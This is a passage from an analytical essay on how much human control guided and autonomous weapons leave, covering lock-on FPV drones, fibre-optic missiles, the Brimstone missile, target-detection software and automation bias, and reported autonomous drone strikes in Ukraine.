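According to this view, a pilot's decision is complete at lock-on, just as a shooter's is complete when they pull the trigger. Neither the shooter nor the bullet makes any decisions while the bullet is in the air. Proponents say a missile's steering only makes its flight more accurate.

The United States came close to this comparison in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that when a person intends to strike a specific target and homing makes the hit more reliable, the legal analysis is almost the same as for a "dumb" weapon, because the person is using the weapon in the same way. In an earlier paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it argued that weapons that do what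 operators intend can "effectuate their intentions" to obey the law.

The record of unguided weapons strengthens the argument. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets. Those crews had also chosen a target, but their choice often had little effect on where the bombs fell. Work says that guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. He also warns that a rule requiring live human supervision of every weapon could push commanders back to less accurate weapons.

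Unlike a bullet, a guided weapon can change targets after lock-on. Its tracker can jump from the designated object to another one nearby, an error called a track swap, and the weapon then homes on the new object as accurately as it would have homed on the old one. A bullet's errors scatter around a line that the shooter chose, so a careful shooter can look along that line to see who else is on it. Somebody may still step in front of the bullet, but it will not turn toward them. A pilot cannot rule out a track swap by looking along a line of fire, because the weapon may turn toward anything nearby that the tracker might confuse with the target.

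Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who likened a homing munition to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". The police choose the suspect and remain answerable for the dog. They also have to consider who else is in the street before they release it. This is especially important with homing munitions, which Scharre says generally cannot be recalled.

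The American paper's example is more like the dog than the bullet. An operator fires at an air-defence system, and the missile finds it by comparing radar emissions with a stored library. If a second system of the same type is transmitting nearby, the missile cannot tell from the library alone which one the operator meant. The paper accepts that operators may rely on such a function only to the degree that it performs "accurately and consistently in selecting and engaging the correct targets".

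Defenders of the view can reply that track swaps are rare and that drones flown by hand miss too. CSIS's interviews support the second point. They put the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent for drones flown by hand and 70 to 80 percent for those with autonomous navigation, which includes the automatic final approach. At the midpoints of these ranges, about 85 of 100 hand-flown drones would fail, compared with about 25 of 100 automated ones. Automation would then cause more wrong strikes per drone only if a failed automatic attack were more than three times as likely as a failed manual one to hit the wrong thing.

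These figures come largely from people who make or use the drones. They count failures of every kind, including drones that never got near a target, and do not show how many failures ended in a strike on something else. The claim that swaps are rare has less support. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that the drones could not reliably hit moving targets, which suggests they had trouble following them, though a drone that loses a truck may crash into the road without switching to another target.

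The reply, if it succeeds, rests on the tracker's record in use. The bullet comparison was meant to make that record irrelevant by showing that steering merely carries out the human's decision, but it cannot show this for a weapon that may switch targets.

### When the link fails without a lock

When jamming brings down a drone that has no lock, its explosive lands somewhere nobody chose, whereas a locked drone at least carries the explosive toward something a person picked out. The United States argued in its 2019 paper that using a reliable homing function could count as a precaution to protect civilians. Pilots also want homing because it helps them hit their targets. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian pilot known as Mex, who hit a tank with one of these drones, says his crew could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

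The argument does not cover drones that lose their link before the pilot has found a target. Without lock-on, a drone that loses its link in the last few hundred metres will usually crash near the target, so lock-on mostly turns that crash into a hit. If the pilot chose badly, or a civilian has since walked up to the target, the crash might have been the better outcome.

Engineers can also make a weapon destroy itself when it loses contact. Blaze, an interceptor drone made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, does this even after a person has confirmed the attack and the software is homing in. The United States (2020) put self-destruct mechanisms first in a list of ways that autonomous technology could reduce the danger to civilians. A ground-attack drone with this feature would be much less useful near Russian jammers, which could then stop an attack by cutting the link. That is a good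 military reason to prefer lock-on, but it does not show that the pilot's decision was complete, because someone who considered the decision unfinished could still prefer a locked drone to one that falls when it loses its link.

### Time to think

A gunner who can take cover right after firing may be able to choose a target more carefully than one who must stay at the sight until impact. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control of such weapons, cites research showing that fighters under time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information, often with disastrous results. It gives the example of American F-15 pilots who shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort. The 2020 American list of benefits also includes less need to fire immediately in self-defence.

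Javelin gunners, though, can take cover only after they have made the decision. Knowing that they will soon be able to may steady them while they identify the vehicle, but it may also tempt them to rush the shot.

For FPV pilots, the time pressure comes from the video link, because they have to designate the target before they lose the picture. But they do not have to fly the hardest part of the attack by hand, so they can pay more attention to what the target is.

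Armies may not give pilots that time. According to UNIAN, Ukraine wants to use autonomy to cut the number of decisions each operator makes and possibly to let one person control many drones at once. Brave1, the government-backed defence technology platform, said in 2025 that the time between finding a target and destroying it was the key factor. CSIS found that training on drones with automatic functions now takes between 30 minutes and a day, down from many hours of flying. That may be enough to learn how to mark a truck, but it leaves little time to learn to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

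### What the view assumes

The view rests on three assumptions. One is that the choice of target was the person's own. This is easiest to accept when a pilot searches the ground, finds a vehicle and marks it, and harder when software draws boxes around possible targets and the pilot approves one. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the guidance system of the LITAVR, a drone made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, identifies the target and steers to it, while the operator controls only the speed in the last phase. The ministry's description does not make clear how much the operator helped identify the target.

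The view also assumes that the tracker stays on the chosen object. If a simple tracker shifts to a neighbouring vehicle, the pilot's reason for the choice no longer applies, and the tracker cannot detect this.

The view also assumes that nothing important changes before impact, such as a crew surrendering or an ambulance arriving. American officials never fielded LOCAAS, a munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, because they feared it would strike the wrong things, especially if it searched for longer or over a larger area. Lock-on drones fly without human control for a much shorter time, toward an object that someone has already chosen. Even so, a drone can take 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, compared with about one second for a rifle bullet.

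## The view that a person should keep control until impact

A locked drone takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, and during that time its camera gets a better view of the target than the pilot had when marking it. People who think a person should keep control until impact object that lock-on wastes this view. They agree that choosing a target takes judgment, but they want a person to be able to change the choice for as long as the weapon can still turn. This requires a link that carries pictures back and commands out until the weapon strikes.

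People who hold this view argue first that a pilot sees the target better as the drone gets closer. On the pilot's screen, a truck 100 metres away is ten times as tall and ten times as wide as the same truck at a kilometre, so it covers a hundred times as many pixels. A pilot who marked a dark smudge on a road from a kilometre away may be able to make out a red cross or a load of furniture at 100 metres. A person who is still watching can also see if the tracker switches to the wrong vehicle.

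Defense Update, a military trade publication, applied the argument to wars among civilians. Armies once expected to attack columns of tanks, which have a distinct signature that software can search for. Irregular fighters have no such signature, though a human viewer can often recognise them. They may also come into the open only briefly, with civilians close by. Defense Update concluded that these wars were bringing human operators back into weapon guidance.

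### Guidance through a glass thread

The surest way to keep the link is a fibre-optic cable, a thread of glass that carries signals as pulses of light. The cable unwinds from a spool on the weapon, so the weapon does not drag it along. It carries video to the operator and steering commands back to the weapon. Radio jammers cannot block the signal because it is light, and hills cannot block it because it follows the cable around them.

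The US Army began work on fibre guidance in 1978 and flew test missiles in 1984. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the first demonstrator, FOG-M, used the motor of a TOW missile and replaced its guidance wire with a fibre that also carried back the picture from a television camera in the nose. Jacobs (1989), in *The Fiberoptic Guided Missile (FOG-M)*, described a gunner who sat in a launch vehicle hidden behind high ground, chose a target on a video screen and locked on. Unlike a Javelin gunner, the FOG-M gunner did not need a direct view of the tank.

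A later version, the Enhanced Fiber Optic Guided Missile (EFOG-M), was to reach 15 kilometres. According to GAO's *Enhanced Fiber Optic Guided Missile* (1995), crews would launch it toward an area where other troops had reported the enemy, and the gunner could step in at any point in the flight to lock on to a target. Until then the missile would navigate with its own instruments. Meanwhile, the gunner could turn the seeker to look at anything of interest, according to FAS's *Enhanced Fiber Optic Guided Missile (EFOGM)*.

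A link that lets the gunner choose a target during flight, like the EFOG-M's optical fibre, also lets the crew launch before anyone has chosen one. If the fibre broke at that stage, a live missile would be in the air with no designated target, whereas a Javelin's target is always designated before launch.

GAO found that the Army's test plan required gunners to show that they could recognise targets through the seeker but set no minimum for how often they had to identify them correctly. GAO considered that figure critical to the weapon's effectiveness.

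The Army never bought the missile in large numbers. Three earlier versions had cost more than $440 million, and a trial batch of 300 missiles and 12 launch vehicles would cost about $280 million more. A Pentagon official complained that one of the earlier versions did not fit anywhere in the Army's structure, and that air defence, artillery and infantry had passed it around among themselves. *EFOGM*, an article on the popular military website We Are The Mighty, reports that the Army eventually cancelled the funding.

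### Changing the attack in flight

Rafael, an Israeli arms company, had more success with the idea. More than 20 armies use its Spike missiles, according to Defense Update. FlightGlobal describes three ways to fire the Spike-ER, a helicopter version with a range of eight kilometres. In the first and simplest, the missile is fire-and-forget. In the second, the gunner locks on, fires, and then adjusts the aim point using the picture sent back through a fibre. In the third, the gunner fires first and locks on during the flight.

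The larger Spike NLOS, which the Israeli army calls Tamuz, sends its picture back by radio. Lockheed Martin, which offers the missile to American buyers, gives its range as 32 kilometres on its product page, *Spike NLOS*. The missile's range is not limited by the length of a cable, but its radio link, unlike a cable, can be jammed.

While the link works, the operator of such a weapon can correct the aim, which moves the point of impact but keeps the same target. If empty ground is within reach, the operator can also call off the attack. Defense Update says Tamuz crews can do this at the last moment to avoid harming people nearby.

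Switching to another target in flight is harder to justify by the argument for human judgment. Moshe Cohen, a Rafael consultant, told FlightGlobal that the Spike-ER's gunner can change targets "according to the evolving situation". The original target may have gone through several checks before launch, as when Volkov's unit found a vehicle with a reconnaissance drone and he then ordered the attack. A gunner who switches in flight picks the new target within seconds and may have only the missile's own picture to judge it by. So although the link lets the gunner correct a bad choice, the new target may be chosen less carefully than the original.

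Fibre-optic FPV drones give the pilot more freedom than a missile does, because they can slow down, hover and look again. Zhluktenko, the analyst from Ukraine's 413th Regiment, considers close reconnaissance one of their best uses. According to his account in Channel 24, pilots study bunkers and dugouts through a clear picture before deciding whether to strike. He also says pilots increasingly use the drones for ambushes, and some pretend that the drone has broken down, then attack when a Russian soldier walks up to it. A British medic working in Ukraine described Russian drones that sit in the grass until a group of soldiers passes.

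The ambushes show that pilots can use a clear picture for whatever purpose they have. Drone pilots with a working link and full control have also struck civilians. Control until impact lets a person hold back, but that matters only if the person is willing to.

### Why the RAF added a laser to Brimstone

The Brimstone missile is the best-known case of an air force giving a person more control over a weapon that already worked without it. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a missile that fast jets could fire at massed Soviet armour without anyone holding a laser on each tank. The designers started from the American Hellfire and replaced its laser seeker with a radar that could find vehicles by itself. When Brimstone entered service, on 31 March 2005 according to CSIS, the Soviet Union no longer existed and British aircrews were fighting insurgents in Iraq.

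Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* says that a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to this kind of radar. The rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may open fire, required a person to watch the attack until impact. A small laser seeker was therefore added beside the radar in the missile's nose, so that the crew could pick out one vehicle and keep a laser spot on it while the missile flew.

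Official statements from the time were much vaguer. Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, then head of the RAF, confirmed the new seeker on 23 June 2008 and said it would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The Ministry of Defence told FlightGlobal that the work would make existing weapons more suitable for their environment, but declined to give details. Neither mentioned rules of engagement in the statements FlightGlobal quoted.

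That explanation comes from the trade press and the manufacturer, MBDA. In 2011 FlightGlobal reported that the original radar seeker was incompatible with the rules for the wars then under way. MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2018) advertises an operator in the loop as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The explanation fits the official wording and is probably right, but it does not show exactly what the rules required, and the phrase "until the moment of impact" comes from a magazine's paraphrase.

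The date of the new Brimstone's first use is uncertain. FlightGlobal says it first saw combat in Afghanistan in 2008, while RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* gives 2009 for the missile's first operational use. The later date seems more likely for Afghanistan, because the Tornado jets that carried Brimstone were not due to arrive there until early 2009.

MBDA claimed that its Brimstone missile had a mission success rate of more than 98 percent in Afghanistan and Libya. A 2013 British government announcement, *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks*, also praises the missile's accuracy against moving and fleeting targets. Both claims concern hitting the chosen vehicle, and a hit would presumably count as a success even if the crew had misjudged who was inside.

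The laser gave the crew control until impact, but Brimstone has no camera, so their view of the target does not get sharper as the missile approaches. They watch from the aircraft, which may be up to 12 kilometres from the target.

The RAF also kept the older radar-guided mode. During the 2011 campaign in Libya, NATO found a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, and Tornado crews fired about two dozen Brimstones in one salvo. The radar guided each missile to a separate vehicle. An official summary reported seven or eight vehicles on fire and listed further losses as likely. Until then, crews in combat had used the laser and fired one missile at a time. The RAF therefore seems to have required control until impact for certain places and targets, but let software choose the individual vehicles when the target was a concentration of armour. Brimstone remains in service on the Typhoon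 jet, and Think Defence reports that in October 2026 the ministry announced clearances for its use on the RAF's Protector drone.

### What the cable costs

dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026), a German explainer, traces the main limits on fibre drones to the spool, which restricts both range and payload. Estimates of its weight vary, probably because longer cables need bigger spools. Ukrainian manufacturers told Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that theirs weigh more than a kilogram. Engineers at Technohawk, a Ukrainian drone company, gave a maximum of five kilograms in Roche (2026), in *A Revolution in Drone Warfare*, and said that pilots must carry less explosive as a result. They also said that fibre drones are harder to manoeuvre than small FPV drones, and that soldiers on the ground can spot the bulky canister and shoot the drone down.

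The cable is fragile. Drones use fibre without the sheath that protects an internet cable, and it catches on branches in woodland. Technohawk's chief engineer said that a single car or animal crossing the line can break it. Zhluktenko said some soldiers carry scissors and cut any cable they see. Where many cables run back to one place, they can also lead the enemy to the pilots, who then have to move often.

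Poor manufacturing adds to these losses. A Ukrainian crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. An officer from the Khartiia unit recalled when soldiers had to assemble spools, drones and control stations from different suppliers, and many of the drones crashed for no obvious reason.

A person who must guide a weapon until impact can also do little else. With lock-on, a pilot can mark a target and turn to the next drone, but the pilot of a fibre-optic drone stays with it until it strikes. RBC-Ukraine reports that the Ukrainian company 3DTech sells a control station for up to five fibre drones at once. One console can control all five, or three consoles can share them. This saves equipment, but one person can hardly watch five final approaches closely, so pilots would have to stagger the attacks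 or divide them among themselves. The company's development chief also admitted that the five cables could tangle at launch.

Cost may become the biggest obstacle. The price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, partly because data centres need it too, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of TAF Industries, said the fibre for one drone with a 30-kilometre range can cost nearly $1,000. That is more than twice the 2025 price of the complete Vyriy drone with a lock-on module.

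Some Ukrainian manufacturers have responded by switching to radio or to Starlink terminals, which cost about $300. According to Zhluktenko, a steep dive can break a Starlink connection, so manufacturers that choose Starlink save money but risk the operator losing control just before impact. Drones that use Starlink need lock-on far more than drones controlled through a cable.

### How common fibre drones are

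Both armies first used fibre-guided attack drones in late 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*, and Russia adopted them on a large scale in 2024. Ukraine adopted them more slowly. A captain at Pokrovsk told Roche that only a few formations had any, and that those formations built their own.

In January 2026 Serhii Melnyk, a Ukrainian military analyst, told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Most units flew them 15 to 25 kilometres. Deliveries have since accelerated. *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives defence ministry figures of 374,000 for all of 2025 and more than 92 percent of that number in 2026 by April. That is roughly 86,000 a month or more, about 15 percent of the 580,000 FPV drones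 a month that Azhnyuk expected Ukraine to build this year. The two counts may not cover the same drones, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

Some units rely on fibre far more heavily. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are fibre drones, up from about 20 percent. The Guard is one part of the Ukrainian forces, so its share is weak evidence about the rest.

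Russian production is harder to estimate. The manufacturer of the Knyaz Vandal, a Russian fibre drone with a range of up to 40 kilometres, claims that Russia makes as many as 50,000 a month. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) cites a 19 November report by Beskrestnov that Russian forces had begun using more Molniya drones on fibre. The Molniya also comes with lock-on, so Russia is using both methods to counter jamming on the same airframe. Hezbollah uses fibre drones as well, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) notes cables as long as 50 kilometres.

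### A lock that the operator can undo

Engineers can also combine the two approaches, so that software steers toward a locked target while a person watches and can step in. The Tamuz missile guides itself after launch, but the operator sees through its camera and can move the aim point, choose another target or abort. In Ukrainian practice, an FPV pilot with a lock-on module and a working radio link can similarly override the software.

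The Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor, which hunts Russian attack drones, gives its operator less control. According to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, the system highlights a target at up to two kilometres, the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button, and the drone flies the rest of the way itself. The operator can still change the thrust and detonate the drone remotely. Detonating it early would end the attack, but the operator apparently cannot steer toward a different target without first taking back control. The defence ministry's description, however, mentions only control of speed.

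The combined design keeps the tracker's steady steering, but the operator must watch for errors during a few seconds when everything usually goes as planned. Someone who has marked a target and let go of the stick may be slower to react than someone who is still flying. Defense Update describes the Tamuz crews' power to abort but does not report how often they have used it, so its practical value is hard to judge.

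### When the link fails in the last seconds

The difference between these designs shows most clearly when the connection drops just before impact.

| Weapon | While the link works | If the link fails in the last seconds |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone on radio, no lock-on | Pilot steers and can pull away | Nobody steers; the drone usually crashes near the target |
| FPV drone on fibre, no lock-on | Pilot steers and can pull away | Nobody steers; the usual cause is a broken cable rather than jamming |
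| FPV drone on radio with lock-on | Software steers, pilot can override | Software continues toward whatever it is following |
| Blaze interceptor | Software steers after a person confirms | The drone destroys itself |

A drone that combines human control with automatic lock-on becomes a fire-and-forget weapon if it loses its link after locking on, and a radio drone is most likely to lose its link on the final approach. A fibre-optic link is better at keeping a person in control until impact, because the cable can break anywhere along the route and the risk does not rise sharply when the drone drops behind a treeline.

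Someone who wants a person in control until impact therefore has to decide what the weapon should do when control is lost. If it continues on the last lock, the person's earlier choice has to be sufficient, as those who consider the decision complete at lock-on believe. If it destroys itself, as Blaze does, a fibre drone is far less likely to be lost this way than a radio drone, because jammers cannot break its cable link.

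Even a perfect link does not give a person control all the way to impact. Suppose an operator needs two seconds to notice a child, decide to abort and move the stick. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in that time and then still has to turn. Brimstone flies faster than sound and would cover at least 680 metres. Zhluktenko considers it a drawback that fibre drones are slower than ordinary FPV drones, but the lower speed lets their pilots change their minds later in the approach.

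## The view that software already does part of the choosing

On a third view, the software in some drones already does part of the choosing, because it divides the scene into possible targets and background before the operator decides anything. It searches the picture first and draws target boxes, rectangles around the objects it has detected, and the operator accepts one or ignores them all. People who consider the decision complete at lock-on and people who want control until impact both start instead from a case in which a person looks at a picture, finds an object and marks it.

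A simple tracker cannot do this, because it does not recognise what it follows. A detector compares the picture with a target profile, a general description of a kind of object such as "tank". Engineers build the profile by showing the detector thousands of example images. The detector scores how well each part of a new picture matches the profile, and draws a box wherever the score passes a threshold that somebody set beforehand.

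### Four steps from marking to delegating

Choosing can pass to software by degrees.

| Step | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a point | Finds the target and marks any spot in the picture | Follows the marked patch |
| Snapping to an object | Finds the target and marks it roughly | Moves the mark onto a nearby object it has detected |
| Picking from boxes | Accepts one of the boxes on the screen, or none | Searches the picture and proposes objects |
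| Searching an area | Sets the area, and usually the kinds of target, before launch | Finds an object there and attacks it |

Marking a point leaves the whole choice to the person.

A pilot who tries to mark a small moving truck through shaky video can easily mark the road beside it, and snapping corrects the mistake. But if two trucks are driving close together, the software may determine which one the drone will hit. The pilot may not notice, because the mark moves by only a few pixels.

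When software draws boxes around possible targets, the person still makes the final choice, but from the targets the software has marked. Wild Hornets' April 2024 test drone worked this way, as does the AURA AI module on the Kolibri.

In an area search, the person never sees the object. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and strikes targets without human intervention, and of these steps, only area search clearly meets that description.

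The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module spans several steps in one product. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, which repeats an article from the trade site NextGenDefense, lists three modes: manual tracking (green), "AI targeting" (red), and a mode that uses a neural network tuned to armoured vehicles (blue). The module also has a function that refines the target late in the flight.

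In the green mode, the pilot seems to mark a point. The description of the other two modes is too short to show whether the software moves the pilot's mark onto an object, proposes objects, or only tracks what the pilot has marked more reliably. None of the modes appears to be an area search, since the operator selects the target.

Even so, the engineers who picked the training images for the blue mode decided what counts as armour, and a pilot who switches to blue accepts their definition before seeing a vehicle. Some armies build ambulances on the same tracked chassis as their troop carriers. A detector tuned to armour might well score both highly, and the pilot would have to spot the red cross.

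### When choosing turns into approving

Critics of target boxes worry that a person who at first chooses among the boxes will eventually just approve them. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestions automation bias. It can lead a person to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook whatever the machine did not point out.

An invented example shows how much depends on the operator's checking. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, ten of them military vehicles. A good detector might box nine of the ten and wrongly box only 2 percent of the other 990. The operator will see about 29 boxes, 20 of them around the wrong thing. An operator who rejects four out of five wrong boxes will still accept about four. The tenth military vehicle has no box, so an operator who looks only at boxes will miss it.

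The same detector's boxes would be right far more often on a stretch of front where 900 of the 1,000 objects were military. It would correctly box 810 and wrongly box two. An operator who learned to trust the boxes there would also trust them in a town, where most vehicles are civilian.

Engineers also cannot remove both errors by moving the threshold. Raising it produces fewer false boxes but misses more real targets, and lowering it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold is judging which mistake is worse, perhaps months before the attack.

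Time pressure also discourages operators from checking the software's choice. The video link may be about to fail, and accepting a box takes one action, while rejecting it means searching again with less signal. According to UAS Vision, new operators reportedly learn to use the TFL-1 in about ten seconds, which is too little time to learn when the software is likely to be wrong.

### What experiments have found

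In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested whether people overlook what a machine does not point out. Participants looked for targets hidden in terrain while also watching a display, which on some trials showed them where to look. The cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This distraction was smaller with a hand-held display than with one mounted on a helmet. An old laboratory study cannot show how often drone pilots would overlook targets, but its cues worked much like a box drawn around a target on a pilot's screen.

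Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people give way to bad advice. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a quick series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and choose whether to fire. A robot gave an opinion, which was random, and they could keep or change their answer.

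Participants usually changed their answer when the robot disagreed. They were right about 70 percent of the time at first and about 50 percent after hearing the advice, which is no better than chance. They also became more confident when the robot agreed and less confident when it disagreed.

The test is a worst case, because following good advice makes sense and no army would knowingly field a detector that guessed. Participants also had to rely on a fleeting memory, whereas a pilot with live video can look again. In one respect, though, the test made advice easier to resist than it is on a drone's screen. Participants made up their own minds before the robot gave its advice, but a pilot sees the box first and may never form an independent opinion.

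*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could take a suggestion from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new targeting module could leave them at the stage where they are most likely to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey with nothing at stake, and none of the three experiments tested drone pilots in combat.

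### The case for boxes

Operators miss a lot without help. CSIS reports from its interviews that automatic recognition helps operators whose performance suffers from fatigue, stress or uneven skill, and that it can pick out decoys and camouflage that fool people. A tired pilot with a grainy picture may find a truck under a tree only because the software drew a box around it. The cueing experiment supports this, since the cues improved the search for expected targets.

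Defenders can also argue that the boxes only help a pilot search, since the pilot is still free to mark something else and can ignore the boxes without being any worse off than a pilot who never had them. That is true for a careful pilot with time to spare. The experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that it is not true for everyone, because a cue changes where people look.

The evidence on decoys is also mixed. CSIS reports that Ukrainian systems still have difficulty tracking camouflaged and fast-moving targets, and that detectors need a constant supply of fresh battlefield images to stay accurate. Ukrainian companies favour small models and train them on small sets of images, some from their own combat footage and some from social media. Small sets are less likely to include unusual vehicles, unusual angles or civilian vans painted green.

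### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them, a fixed-wing Molniya, failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

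Kramer (2026) reported on the attack seven weeks later in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and forensic team he cites say that people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that once it was close, onboard software selected the exact target without a pilot. They think it was most likely heading for the propane tanks.

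Meduza's *NYT* (2026) supports the finding that nobody was steering the drones with evidence that they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting. Investigators also found small commercial Nvidia computers inside drones of this type. Ukrainian officials said the computer from this attack was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

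Only part of this has outside confirmation. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the reading of its code comes only from Ukrainian officials. They have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, although the two intact drones make their account more believable.

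The drone's target is less certain than the fact that it had no pilot. It hit a wall, so the point of impact does not show what it was aiming at, and there was no video link to record its last seconds. The code lists propane tanks, so the software could attack them, but it may not have found one before the crash. The drone may still have been navigating by landmarks when it hit the building. In that case, a navigation error killed three people before the software chose a target, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall.

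Descriptions of the weapon vary too. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", while Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were deciding to strike. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people chose the place and the kinds of object in advance and the software only had to find an example there.

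Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports the wider claim that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* notes that Russia had been using the V2U, another drone with the same module, in combat since February 2025 and had tested self-targeting on it for months. Bondar's wording is therefore safer, because a V2U may have killed someone without anybody examining the wreckage.

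The case is only partly an example of software choosing badly. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at petrol stations and military recruitment centres, and they do not know why. If they are right, a person chose a civilian petrol station in a city, and that decision endangered the people there whichever tank or pump the software selected.

A pilot with a working link might have seen the people below and turned away, or might have carried on. Kramer mentions some experts who argue that weapons with AI are safer than bombs and shells, which cannot sense what they will hit. That argument depends on what the software looks for. Accounts of the code from Zaporizhzhia mention objects to attack but no check for people nearby.

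It is also unclear how common such drones are. Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests in the city to May 2026. A specialist interviewed in LB.ua's Ukrainian article *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (7 October 2026) said it was probably too early to speak of mass use, but acknowledged having an incomplete picture. The specialist expected Russia to scale up the technology very quickly once it was stable.

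### Ukraine's reported autonomous strikes

Ukraine may have used an area search to kill people two years earlier. New Scientist published the claim on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who supplied the technology.

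Lrytas.lt's *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, gives the fullest account of the test. A Ukrainian unit that Kokhanovskyy did not name launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres toward the front in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software looked for targets and attacked them. The drones sent back no video and could not receive orders. Kokhanovskyy said they would destroy everything they found in the area.

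By that description, people chose only the area and the time and left the rest to the software. A mode tuned to armour at least excludes most other targets. But if the drones attacked whatever they found, the unit had to be certain that no civilians or Ukrainian soldiers were in the area, because the software would not correct a mistake.

The evidence is thin. The unit sent piloted drones over the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy summarised what they found as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He was not at the test. According to Channel 24, nobody has published video or other proof. Both armies were fighting hard for Chasiv Yar, so artillery or an ordinary drone could have caused the deaths. The defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions.

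*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal commentary by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako, treats the claim as unconfirmed and explains why such claims are hard to settle. A drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, so investigators cannot reconstruct what it attacked or why. Other reports were less cautious. By August, Tom's Hardware was stating as fact, in its article on Zaporizhzhia, that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024.

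It is unclear whether the test was the first of its kind. Lrytas.lt mentions 2023 reports that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help, though nobody confirmed any deaths. A 2021 UN report suggested that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made quadcopter, might have attacked people on its own in 2020.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until 17 July, told the New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in recent months against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza adds that no deaths from these attacks have come to light. Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests, but he also wants more such weapons. According to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, he told the Times that robots and drones should fight wherever possible. He has since founded a defence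 company to build networks of armed robots and sensors, as C4ISRNET's *Former Ukraine defense minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026) reports.

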